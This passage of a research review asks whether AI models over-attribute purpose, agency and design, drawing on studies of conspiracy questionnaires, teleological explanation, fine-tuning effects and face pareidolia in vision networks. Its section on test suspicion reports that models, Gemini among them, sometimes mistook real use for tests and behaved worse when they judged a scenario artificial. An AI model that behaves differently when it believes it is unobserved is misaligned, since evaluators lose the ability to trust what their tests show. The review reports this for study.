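Mai and colleagues also looked for what inside the models produces the high ratings. They added a reminder to consider uncertainty and compared three small models' activations with and without it, using a tool that separates activations into features that people can label. The reminder strengthened features related to weighing evidence and alternative explanations, and weakened those related to details of the story. When they added the ten largest changes directly to the activations, without the reminder, the average rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48 in Llama and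 from 5.12 to 4.04 in Gemma 2.

The change might only have made the models more reluctant to answer "likely". Applying it to the stories with direct evidence would show whether it did.

### Predicting an answer and endorsing it

Psychologists also use questionnaires to measure people's general readiness to believe in conspiracies. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) combined four of these questionnaires into a set of 126 items and gave it to four open models: Gemma 3, a version of Gemma 3 without its safeguards, Qwen3 and Mistral Small. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (strong agreement).

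Items about truth being hidden from the public averaged 3.8, items about there being no coincidences averaged 3.4, and items about UFOs averaged 2.2. The models gave neutral or disagreeing answers to items about secret groups controlling events and about mistrust of science. Corso and colleagues describe the overall result as moderate agreement with core conspiracy beliefs.

These results are limited evidence that models infer agents that don't exist. The items about secret groups most plainly posit a hidden agent, and the models agreed with them less than with vaguer claims about hidden truth. The idea that nothing happens by coincidence is closer to inferring a designer, but only eight items expressed it. Some items are also at least partly true. One is that the government has secretly employed people to assassinate others, which some governments have done. Another is that some events happen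 differently from the way scientists claim, and scientists would agree that they are sometimes wrong.

A bigger problem is that Corso and colleagues told the models to "predict an answer" to each item and didn't ask whether the statement was true. A model that answers 4 may have estimated, perhaps correctly, that a typical respondent would moderately agree, just as a pollster can predict that many voters will believe a rumour without believing the rumour. The scores could therefore reflect the models' predictions of how people would answer, without showing how the models themselves would explain an event.

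Other results in the study fit this interpretation. When the prompt listed conspiracy beliefs held by the respondent, average agreement with the conspiracy items rose above 4.5 while scores on the control items hardly changed, as expected if the models predict what the described person would say. When the prompt instead described a respondent's age, sex, race, wealth and politics, scores moved towards neutral. The models also predicted more agreement from Republicans than from Democrats and from poorer people than from richer ones, in line with some surveys of real people.

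The models may also be somewhat inclined to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement. They moderately agreed with items about open-minded thinking, which people who believe in conspiracies tend to endorse less. Their answers to deliberately odd control questions were close to neutral, so they didn't agree with everything.

An experimenter could separate prediction from endorsement by asking a model, in separate conversations, how a typical adult would answer each item and how likely the statement is to be true. Comparing the predictions with real survey averages would show whether they are accurate. A model that predicts 3.8 for people but rates the statement as improbable has learned about a human tendency without sharing it. Responses to Mai and colleagues' stories are less ambiguous because the researchers ask what "you" think, although they also ask the model to imagine being an office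 administrator or an investor.

### The missing test for designers

No published study seems to have asked language models whether someone made a sequence, an arrangement or a natural structure on purpose, or measured how readily they accept arguments from apparent design.

The simplest test would use rows of coins, some tossed and others arranged by a person. In separate trials, researchers would ask the model whether a row contains a pattern, what produced the row, and whether anyone chose the order on purpose. This would show at which step the model's mistakes begin.

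The experimenter would have to tell the model how common arranged rows are, because the right answer depends on it. The rule for combining this with the evidence is

odds of design = prior odds × P(row | design) / P(row | chance).

Eight coin tosses all come up heads by chance once in 2⁸ = 256 attempts on average. If a person arranging eight coins would choose all heads one time in ten, that row is 0.1 × 256 = 25.6 times as likely to result from arranging as from tossing. If half of all rows are arranged, the probability that a person arranged this one is about 96%. If only one row in a thousand is arranged, the probability is about 2.5%. A model that attributes the same eight heads to a person is therefore very likely to be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

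The scoring would have to separate a readiness to see design from an ability to recognise it. Suppose that one model reports design in 90% of arranged rows and 30% of tossed ones, while another reports it in 70% and 10%. A standard method from the study of perception converts each share into a z-score, the point on a normal curve below which that share lies. Ability is then z(hits) − z(false alarms), and the leaning towards or away from design is

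c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

Both models have an ability of about 1.8, but the first leans towards design (c = −0.38) and the second leans away from it (c = +0.38). Only the first would show a bias in the human direction. An experimenter who had rates of this kind from people could also check whether the model leans further towards design than they do.

For natural structures, the experiment could ask whether any being purposefully made them, as Järnefelt and colleagues asked about mountains and giraffes. In one story, explorers on an invented planet might find evenly spaced rings of stones sorted by repeated freezing and thawing. Matching stories would describe rings that settlers had laid out, and others would give no history. Questions about God or the origin of the universe would be less useful, because developers often train assistants to stay neutral on religion, which could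 hide what the model would otherwise infer.

### Models that suspect a test

Models in everyday use sometimes infer that someone has set up a conversation to see how they respond. They may state, in their answers or in the reasoning they write beforehand, that it looks like a test. Such guesses are often right, because developers test models constantly and the tasks models meet in training really do have designers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that GPT-5.2, when asked directly, identified 98.9–100% of transcripts from several kinds of standard tests as tests. Anthropic reports that the internal activity of its Claude Sonnet 5 model largely distinguishes tests from real use. Inferring a test is therefore evidence of bias only when a model does so wrongly, on ordinary inputs.

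The published rates of such false alarms vary widely. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that its behaviour was being tested in 0.018% of real ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 5,500. When a separate copy of the model had to classify the conversations, it labelled 5.38% as tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked six models similar questions about transcripts based on real coding sessions. On average, the models answered "test" for 41% of transcripts written by Claude, 53% of those written by GPT models and 60% of those written by Gemini.

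The way the question was asked may explain some of this variation. A model made to choose between "test" and "real use" may reasonably infer that the set contains many tests, and Li and colleagues warn that mentioning tests can itself prompt the answer "test". The models still distinguished the two fairly well. Across twelve models, a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real conversation 76–89% of the time. That they also had high false-alarm rates suggests they needed little evidence to answer "test", though people might too if asked the same question.

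The unprompted rate of 0.018% is better evidence of what models do in ordinary use, but it excludes any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Some of the 5.38% were hardly mistakes, because someone had set a test, though not the developer. Williams and colleagues report that these conversations largely involved users informally trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

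Google's Gemini may be more prone to false alarms. The November 2025 forum post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 often mistook real situations for tests and treated its surroundings as fabricated. *Gemini's hypothetical present* describes a model reasoning about the actual date as if it were part of an imaginary scenario. A model could well treat a date later than anything in its training text as invented, which would be a mistake about time as much as a suspicion of design. Neither post gives a rate for these errors.

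A model can correctly infer that a situation was designed but misjudge its purpose. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes experiments in which Gemini recognised that a situation was artificial but took it for a hacking puzzle or a simulation without consequences, when the researchers were testing whether it would behave well. This reasoning sometimes made it behave worse. An experiment on designer inference should therefore score whether a model infers a designer separately from what purpose it proposes.

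## What training on human text contributes

A model that calls the chairman's harm intentional, or sees a plot behind three families' stay at a bed and breakfast, may have learned to do so from human writing. But none of the experiments described so far changed a model's pretraining text, so they can't show whether it did. A model could acquire such a bias in at least four ways: by repeating common phrases, by imitating the people who wrote them, by picking it up from psychologists' descriptions of it, or by learning during fine-tuning to give the purpose-based explanations that human raters like. Each would produce a different pattern of errors.

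### Familiar phrases

People often write that the ozone layer protects the Earth or that the Sun keeps us warm. Training on such text makes these phrases more probable, so a model might produce or accept one where it is wrong, without any general leaning towards purposes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, worked out when to expect such errors. They treat the model's task as finding the most probable output for a given input, which by Bayes' rule depends on two factors:

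P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

P(output) is how common the output is in text generally, and P(input | output) is how well the input fits that output. If the input fits only one output, it shouldn't matter how rare that output is, because all the others have a probability of zero. But a model's estimates are imperfect, so it gives some wrong outputs a little probability, and a common wrong output can then be rated more probable than the rare correct one.

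McCoy and colleagues tested whether language models make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, using tasks with a single correct answer. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, but only 53% of the time when it was unlikely. In decoding a message about names that "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 replaced "chanted" with "changed". Given a message in a rarer code, it wrongly answered "To be or not to be".

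The same arithmetic applies to explanations. Suppose writers mention the purpose of some natural thing four times as often as its physical cause, and someone asks a model for the cause. If the model has learned the subject well, it might score the question as fitting the physical cause twenty times as well as the purpose, which makes the cause 20/4 = 5 times as probable as the purpose. If it has learned little about the subject and scores the fit only twice as good, the purpose becomes 4/2 = 2 times as probable as the cause.

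A bias of this kind would be strongest for stock phrases and unfamiliar subjects, and weak for new items such as the paws of a yugren. It could also favor the correct explanation, as with rainbows, which far more writers explain by refraction than by purpose. A model can therefore learn the correction in the same way as the mistake. Which one it produces depends partly on how the question is worded. A question that reads like a biology exam makes a textbook answer more probable.

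McCoy and colleagues call their method "teleological" only because it explains a model's behaviour by the task it was trained to perform. They did not test explanations of nature. They also left fine-tuning out of the analysis because they conjectured that pretraining shapes models more, since it lasts much longer.

### Writers and raters

A writer who thinks that nature provides for people will also explain a newly discovered plant as something provided for people. To predict such a writer well, a model has to learn something more general than stock phrases. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) summarises one account of how this works, in which pretraining gives a model a range of characters to imitate, and fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant.

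If that account is right, the bias should extend to things nobody has written about, and its strength should depend on who the model is imitating. The same base model might explain pointy rocks by their purpose when it continues a seven-year-old's homework, and by erosion when it continues a geology lecture. An assistant might show no bias just because its developers chose a character more like the lecturer. The Gemini models' preference for mechanisms would then be weak evidence of what they learned in pretraining.

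Human ratings could produce a bias toward purpose that the base model lacks. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict which answers they prefer, and adjust the assistant to score well on those predictions. Liquin and Lombrozo's participants cared less about mechanism once an explanation named a function, and raters with the same taste would reward answers that give purposes. If ratings are the source of the bias, it should be weak before fine-tuning and change when different people do the rating. Raters who know some biology could equally train the bias out of the model.

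### Copying a bias from a report about it

Yechiam and Tarabeih, whose study of loss aversion came up earlier, also tested whether models read too much into people's choices. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which shows a preference for Tenits. In another, they preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the two equally would. The models then favoured Tenits about as strongly in both cases, and GPT-4o treated people's choices as a sign of preference in every answer that Yechiam and Tarabeih reviewed. The models had some basis for this inference, though, because the prompt also included the statement that "people tend to treat them differently".

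A model could similarly learn the wrong lesson from text about nature. If a writer says loosely that the ozone layer protects the Earth, the model could learn that the layer exists in order to protect it. A model could then acquire the bias from text by writers who don't have it.

To test the effect of scientific reports, Yechiam and Tarabeih offered the models bets on a coin toss and calculated how heavily each model weighed losses compared with equal gains. A weight of 1 means no bias. GPT-4o's weight was 1.79 after it read an abstract that reported a weight of 1.96 in people, and 1.04 after it read one that reported 1.07. Qwen's weight moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. In a separate test with invented results, an experiment on 43 people swayed the models about as much as one on 10,583.

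The prompts with the abstracts also told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of this effect comes from following instructions. The control condition, which had no abstract, is more relevant to pretraining. GPT-4o's weight there was only 1.09, although its training text very probably included decades of papers on loss aversion. Either training on such papers produces only a slight bias, or fine-tuning removes most of the bias.

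An experimenter could test whether models learn the bias toward seeing purpose from descriptions of it. The experimenter would further train copies of a base model on papers about Kelemen's tests, raising the reported acceptance rates for some copies and lowering them for others. If models learn the bias from descriptions, the copies trained on the higher rates should accept more unwarranted purposes, including ones the papers never mention.

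### Errors that grew with size and then vanished

A bias can also disappear from one generation of models to the next. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 trick puzzles to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, and divided the same puzzles among 455 people. In one puzzle, the number of bats in a cave doubles every day, and they fill the cave in 60 days. The question is how long they took to fill half of it. The correct answer is 59 days, though 30 is tempting.

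The earliest models mostly gave confused answers, and they gave the tempting one less than 5% of the time. The share of tempting answers rose to 21% in a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and to 70–90% in the largest versions, compared with 55% among people. It then fell to 15% in the first ChatGPT model and to zero in the GPT-4 version. The pattern was similar for fifty questions with a hidden false assumption.

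The rise fits the idea that models learn such errors from text, because a model has to be able to parse a puzzle before it can give the intuitive wrong answer. But the largest GPT-3 models made more of these errors than people did. A model that imitated a typical person should have levelled off at the human rate of about 55%, whereas one that favoured familiar patterns could exceed it.

Model size probably doesn't explain the fall, since OpenAI says the first ChatGPT model was fine-tuned from one of those GPT-3 models. Written reasoning explains only part of it. When Hagendorff and colleagues told the GPT-4 version to give just the answer, it still solved 88% of the puzzles, down from 95%. They suggest that more training with human feedback contributed, and that the training data probably included similar puzzles. Models can learn this kind of correction from very few examples. For one type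 of puzzle, two worked examples in the prompt raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 2% to 92%.

Other biases have lasted longer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites a later study in which a wide range of models gave answers consistent with a human bias in 18–57% of cases. Two models built for reasoning were less affected by wording than the rest, but did no better on the other biases. Errors on trick puzzles are easy to correct because each puzzle has one checkable answer, so developers can collect such puzzles and train on them. Few developers are likely to have collected questions about purpose in nature, such as why rocks are pointy.

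### Two models trained on each other's instructions

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests whether models' biases come from pretraining or from fine-tuning. The experiment started from two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different instruction data. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant, while T5's data, Flan, covers more than a thousand kinds of language task. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, to produce twelve models. Models with the same base should have similar biases if those biases come from pretraining, and models with the same instruction data should if they come from fine-tuning.

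They then measured 32 biases in each model. Most of the tests compare a neutral question with one that contains something misleading. For example, a manager has to choose what percentage of a resource to allocate, and the misleading version first asks whether it will be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and positive numbers mean a bias in the human direction. These are the averages over the three seeds for four of the biases:

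| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (being swayed by wording) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (accepting valid arguments only if the conclusion is believable) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Illusion of control | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Anthropomorphism | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Framing and belief bias clearly follow the base model, while the illusion of control depends about equally on the base model and the instruction data. To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of models' scores. Models with different bases were 12% further apart on average than models with the same base. The difference was 4% when they grouped models by instruction data and 1% when they grouped them at random. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

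The effect is real but small, and random variation in fine-tuning also matters. One of the three T5 models trained on Flan scored 0.67 for favouring its own group, while the other two scored slightly below zero. Itzhak and colleagues also used a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it adjusts only a limited set of added parameters, which could have left more of the base model's behaviour intact. But they found the same grouping in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other teams had fully fine-tuned.

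The difference in biases attributed to pretraining could come from the models' design, size or pretraining text, since OLMo and T5 differ in all three. Both models were trained on human writing, so comparing them can't show what biases a model would have without it. The instruction data consists of example answers, so the experiment also doesn't test whether human ratings introduce a bias.

Of the 32 biases, only anthropomorphism, which Itzhak and colleagues describe as attributing human characteristics to non-human entities, directly concerns agency. None concerns explaining nature by purpose or inferring a designer. The anthropomorphism scores are close to zero, and individual runs ranged from −0.12 to 0.12. Whether a score is positive or negative seems to depend on the base model, but the T5 model that its own developers had fine-tuned scored −0.19. The researchers who compiled most of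 the tests chose biases that matter to managers and set the tests in companies, so a model that passed might still attribute purposes to rivers. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about purpose and agency, though its method could be used to study them.

### What fine-tuning reveals and what it hides

This result seems to conflict with the finding that the Knobe effect was nearly absent in six base models and appeared after fine-tuning. But Itzhak and colleagues' base models also showed almost no belief bias on valid arguments until they were fine-tuned. OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 after its developers' fine-tuning, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the two models swapped instruction data, each kept the direction of its bias, though T5's was much weaker. Something in the base models had evidently influenced the direction of the bias, even though their answers before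 fine-tuning hardly showed it.

Itzhak and colleagues therefore distinguish a latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from the observed bias in its answers. This distinction fits the earlier suggestion that the base models' mostly random answers hid a Knobe effect. Llama 3.1 8B's Knobe gap grew from 0.24 to 1.60 points with fine-tuning. If the base model answered meaningfully 15% of the time and randomly otherwise, that would account for the whole increase. The two smallest models had no gap before fine-tuning, so the explanation works for them only if their answers were almost entirely random.

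Both results can therefore be true, but nobody has shown that they are. Gemma models had the largest Knobe gaps after fine-tuning, but Google did both the pretraining and the fine-tuning, so the gaps might reflect either. Swapping the fine-tuning data would also help separate the two. If the tendency is latent, a base model fine-tuned only on recipes, summaries and other tasks without moral judgments should still show the Knobe effect. If fine-tuning creates the tendency, the effect should appear only when the instruction data or the ratings contain such judgments.

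Fine-tuning can also work in the opposite direction and reduce agency attribution. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, asked three small assistants how far various things have minds, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then counteracted the effect of safety training inside the models and asked again:

| Average mind attributed to | People | Assistants as released | Safety training counteracted |
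|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 |
| Other natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 |

Belief in the supernatural also rose, from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3. Kim and colleagues suggest that training models not to claim to be conscious also makes them less likely to attribute minds to other things. Counteracting this training brought the models' attributions of mind to animals closer to people's, but raised their attributions to other natural things well above people's. If this revealed what the models had learned from text, they had learned to attribute more mind to nature than people do.

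A simpler possibility is that the change made the models more willing to agree with anything. Their ratings of human minds didn't rise significantly, but those ratings were already high, at 7.00. Questions about physical properties, such as whether a mountain is durable, would be a better control. Kim and colleagues used such questions when they compared the models' internal representations, but they don't report how the models answered them.

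Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, with its fine-tuned version, using a questionnaire designed for people. Five of its items measure whether someone sees the world as animate and intentional or as mechanical and indifferent. The base model scored within the human range, and the fine-tuned version scored significantly below it. Eight other assistants also scored below people on average, and the gap was larger for these items than for those about whether the world is good, safe or enticing.

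This is the most direct evidence that pretraining gives a model a human-like view of nature as intentional and that fine-tuning weakens it. But it comes from a single pair of models, and the human range is wide. People averaged 3.01 on a scale from 0 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.15, so a model that answered at random, averaging 2.5, would fall within one standard deviation of people. The base model probably was not just guessing, because it scored within the human range on the items about how good the world is, where random answers would fall slightly below that range. Still, its answers varied more from run to run than the fine-tuned model's did, and part of its resemblance to people may be noise.

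### Models that have read only old text

The most informative test would change only the pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different collections of text but rejected the idea as too expensive. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) has since made this kind of comparison on a small scale. It compares small models trained on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with models trained on the same number of words of mixed material, including speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. The collections contain at most 37 million words, however, and models trained on so little text may be too weak to show a bias that larger models would show. Hagendorff and colleagues found that tempting wrong answers were rare until models were large enough to understand the puzzles.

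*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several larger models trained only on historical text, with cutoffs between 1875 and 1930. Such models can pick up the attitudes of their period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, one of which responded to a phrase about "the Jewish question" with a hostile stereotype of the time. Because the prompt named the topic, this shows only that a user could prompt the model to express the prejudice. A larger model from the same project continued a neutral opening with a harmless birth notice.

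The largest model on the 1913 paper's list is talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). They also built a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but trained it on web pages. The model page of their project, talkie-lm, offers the twin for controlled comparisons.

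Such a comparison would be a good way to study inheritance. Talkie's text includes books arguing that living things are so well adapted that they must have had a designer, as well as Darwin's reply to them. But it should not contain the later psychological tests or their answers, because Heider and Simmel's film, Knobe's chairman and Kelemen's rocks all came after 1930. It may include a few earlier descriptions of the bias, since Jean Piaget's work on children who think that people made the sun and the lakes appeared in English in 1929.

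No published study seems to have tested talkie or its twin for beliefs about purpose or design. Levine and colleagues report tests of knowledge, language, arithmetic, programming and the probability the model assigns to descriptions of later events. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to predict talkie's answers to 12 moral questions.

### Comparing talkie with its twin

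The experimenter should use the two base models. Levine and colleagues made the chat version of talkie by fine-tuning the model on conversations with one of Anthropic's Claude models and using another as a judge, and they acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits. But the base model is poor at answering questions freely. In *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests of how well models represent the past, it scored 1.5 when it had to write answers to fill gaps in passages, compared with 85.8 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It did better than every other model when the tests used the probabilities that models assigned to given answers.

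The measure described earlier for pointy rocks is a difference between the logarithms of such probabilities. The experimenter would average it over many natural things for each model, with the same control as before. The effect of the text would be talkie's result minus the twin's. With natural logarithms, a difference of 0.7 would mean that talkie gives purposes about twice the odds that the twin does, since e^0.7 ≈ 2.

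Style could easily distort this result. *Chronologic* reports that modern models can do worse than chance on longer answers from the past, because they assign higher probability to modern wording than to the authentic text. Similarly, talkie might favour "in order that beasts may not rest upon them" only because it sounds like writing from 1900. Writing each purpose and mechanism in both old and modern English would show how much of the difference comes from style.

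Differences in knowledge could also distort the comparison. The twin's training text covers plate tectonics and talkie's doesn't, so talkie might give a purpose for mountain ranges only because it lacks the right mechanism. The experimenter would have to choose things that scientists could already explain in 1930, such as worn rocks and winding rivers, and check that both models can explain them. Talkie would still be at a disadvantage, because its training text came from scans full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw scanned text learn only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%.

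Some later text also got through the developers' filter. Talkie's answers include the fact that Franklin Roosevelt became president and some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* explains that this can happen when an old book has a new preface or added footnotes, or when a library catalogue gives the wrong date. A few psychology papers might have entered the training data in the same way. The experimenter could check by comparing the probability the model assigns to Kelemen's exact sentences with the probability it assigns to close paraphrases, since a model that had memorised the tests should assign much higher probability to the originals.

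Even a clear difference between talkie and its twin would not show which feature of the training text caused it. Talkie's training text differs from the twin's in type as well as age, because web pages contain few patents and court judgments. If talkie favoured explanations based on purpose more than the twin did, the reason could be religious belief in the nineteenth century or just the formal style of its books. A third model trained on modern books, journals, patents and court cases would help to separate these two explanations.

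If talkie and its twin showed the same bias, it could still come from text, because people wrote both collections and may have put the same bias into each. A more precise experiment would train one model on a single collection and another on an edited copy of it. In the copy, every sentence that explains a nonliving natural thing by its purpose would become a plain description, so "rain falls to water the crops" would become "rain falls and waters the crops". If the second model still preferred to explain rocks and rivers by their purpose, it could not have learned this from the explanations that were removed. It might have generalised from what people write about tools, animals and each other, or the preference might come from the learning problem itself.

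## False detections in networks trained without human prose

Editing a whole training collection would be expensive, but many existing neural networks were trained without general human prose. These domain-only systems learn from data on one subject, such as photographs, games or protein sequences. If over-attribution requires training on human text, they should not show it.

A network that only sorts photographs can't explain why rocks are pointy, so researchers have instead tested such networks for a related perceptual error called pareidolia, seeing a face or other meaningful figure in an object or pattern that contains none. Animals can make this error without language. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) note in *Seeing Faces in Things* that rhesus monkeys look longer at images with illusory faces than at images without them, much as people do.

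### A detector trained on human faces

To find out whether machines make the same error, Hamilton and colleagues searched a huge collection of web images for phrases such as "accidental faces" and marked the illusory faces in about 5,000 of the results. They then tested RetinaFace, a network that draws boxes around faces and gives each box a confidence score. It had learned from photographs containing nearly 394,000 labelled human faces.

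They scored it by average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the marked faces and falls when it draws boxes elsewhere. A perfect match with the marked faces would score 100%. Hamilton and colleagues tested two sizes of the network, with and without further training on other faces:

| Further training | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
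| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The original detector missed most of the illusory faces. Training on more human faces hardly helped, but training on animal faces helped much more. In the larger network, animal faces closed half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces (11.8 of 23.5 points), compared with 29% in the smaller network (6.9 of 24.1 points). Hamilton and colleagues report that animal faces closed around half of the gap, which is true only of the larger network. The gap to people is wider still, since even the detectors trained on illusory faces scored far below 100%.

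Animal faces vary more than human ones in colour and structure, so a detector that learns them must accept a wider range of things as faces. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see faces in objects partly because their ancestors needed to notice animals. The experiment can't test that claim about evolution, but it does show that changing the training photographs can make false face detections much more common without any text.

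### Why false faces peak at medium complexity

Hamilton and colleagues offer a simple mathematical reason why people don't see faces everywhere. Suppose a face needs four features (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each in its own region of the image. In a random image, each kind of feature appears in each region λ times on average. If the features occur independently, a region contains exactly one feature of a given kind with probability λe^(−λ), and none with probability e^(−λ).

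A region looks right if it contains exactly one feature of the correct kind and none of the other three kinds. The probability of that is λe^(−λ) × (e^(−λ))³ = λe^(−4λ). All four regions have to look right at once, so

P(face) = (λe^(−4λ))⁴ = λ⁴e^(−16λ).

False faces are most common at λ = 1/4, where a region contains one feature of any kind on average. They then appear in about one random image in 14,000. At λ = 0.05 they are about 25 times rarer, because there are too few features to make a face. At λ = 1 they are more than 600 times rarer, because stray features nearly always spoil the face. A second model, which builds images from waves of different wavelengths, also predicts a peak, at an intermediate number of waves. This is because a face can't form from too few waves, and the more waves there are, the less likely they are to all match a face.

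Hamilton and colleagues tested the prediction by showing people images of random noise and asking how many faces they saw in each, from zero to nine. People saw the most faces in images of medium complexity. Given 5,000 noise images, the detectors that had received further training also found the most faces in those of medium complexity.

These networks were not trained on any text, yet their errors peaked where people's did. Part of the human pattern seems to come from the problem of matching a face to random images, and any system that solves the problem in a similar way could show the same pattern. However, some of these detectors were trained on illusory faces that people had marked, which may have made their errors more like people's.

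### Five networks with different training

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, looked more closely at which kind of training produces the error by comparing five networks with the same design. The networks trained on images from the same set, which covered the faces of 1,714 people and 423 categories of object, but they learned different tasks. One learned both to tell individual faces apart and to sort objects into categories. Others learned only one of these tasks, or learned one in detail while treating all images of the other kind as a single category, "face" or "object". None had trained on illusory faces.

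The test used 96 images: 32 real faces, 32 objects with illusory faces, and 32 similar objects without them. For every pair of images, Gupta and Dobs measured how different a network's internal activity was. They did the same with brain recordings from 22 people who had viewed the images, and then correlated the two sets of differences. They also covered up parts of the illusory faces to find out which pixels made a network answer "face". The last two columns give the average share of pixels in each area that counted towards that answer:

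| Training task | Peak correlation with brain activity | Whole face area | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify faces and categorise objects | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Categorise objects | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Categorise objects and detect faces | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Identify faces | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Identify faces and detect objects | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The three networks that learned to categorise objects matched brain activity better than the two that didn't. They also represented illusory faces as more like real ones. On a measure of this similarity, the network trained only on objects reached 0.31, the one trained on both objects and faces reached 0.25, and the one trained only to identify faces never passed 0.12. That last network separated real faces sharply from everything else. RetinaFace, which was also trained only on human faces, missed most of the illusory ones. Both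 results suggest that seeing faces in objects depends on having learned about more than human faces.

Gupta and Dobs expected the network trained on both tasks to match the brain best, but it didn't. Their evidence for the combination concerns the eyes, which earlier research had found to be the most important feature for people who see illusory faces. The network trained on both tasks relied on the eyes more when it classified an image as a face than when it classified it as an object. Only one other network showed this difference, and there it was negligible. Gupta and Dobs conclude that human-like pareidolia may be a by-product of learning to recognise both faces and objects.

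The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Only 32 of the 96 images showed illusory faces, and the correlations with brain activity cover all 96, so much of the match may come from real faces and ordinary objects. The similarity between illusory and real faces also shrank when Gupta and Dobs controlled for simple visual properties of the images. In addition, a network can represent a socket as somewhat like a face without identifying it as one. Even in people, brain responses to illusory faces were more like responses to objects than to real faces overall.

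### Adding words to images

If text makes the error more likely, models trained on images and text should detect more false faces than networks trained on images alone. The first version of *When Visual Evidence is Ambiguous* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) reported this pattern. Chen and colleagues used Hamilton and colleagues' images and tested whether models classed each illusory face as human, animal, cartoon, alien or something else. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, answered "human" for 73% of the images in which people had seen some other kind of face. ViT, a network trained only to classify photographs, rarely did so. Chen and colleagues concluded that learning from language makes models more likely to interpret ambiguous images as human.

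The latest version has a new title, *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, and includes controls that undermine this conclusion. For 400 images, Chen and colleagues also showed the models a piece of background from the same picture, a scrambled version of the illusory face, and a patch of its average colour. People had not read any of these 400 faces as human. The table shows how often each model answered "human" when the options were short definitions such as "a human face" and "none of the above":

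| Model | Illusory face | Background | Scrambled face | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100.0% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, larger | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| CLIP, smaller | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| ViT (images only) | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

Qwen2-VL and the larger CLIP model (which learned by matching images with captions) answered "human" for about half of the objects, but they did so at least as often for the control backgrounds, so the illusory faces were not the reason. Qwen2-VL also answered "human" when the prompt contained no image. Asked to describe patches of plain colour, it described a person every time, typically "a person standing in a room with a white wall and a window". Perhaps it was defaulting to a common kind of picture, much as a model might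 complete a sentence with a common phrase.

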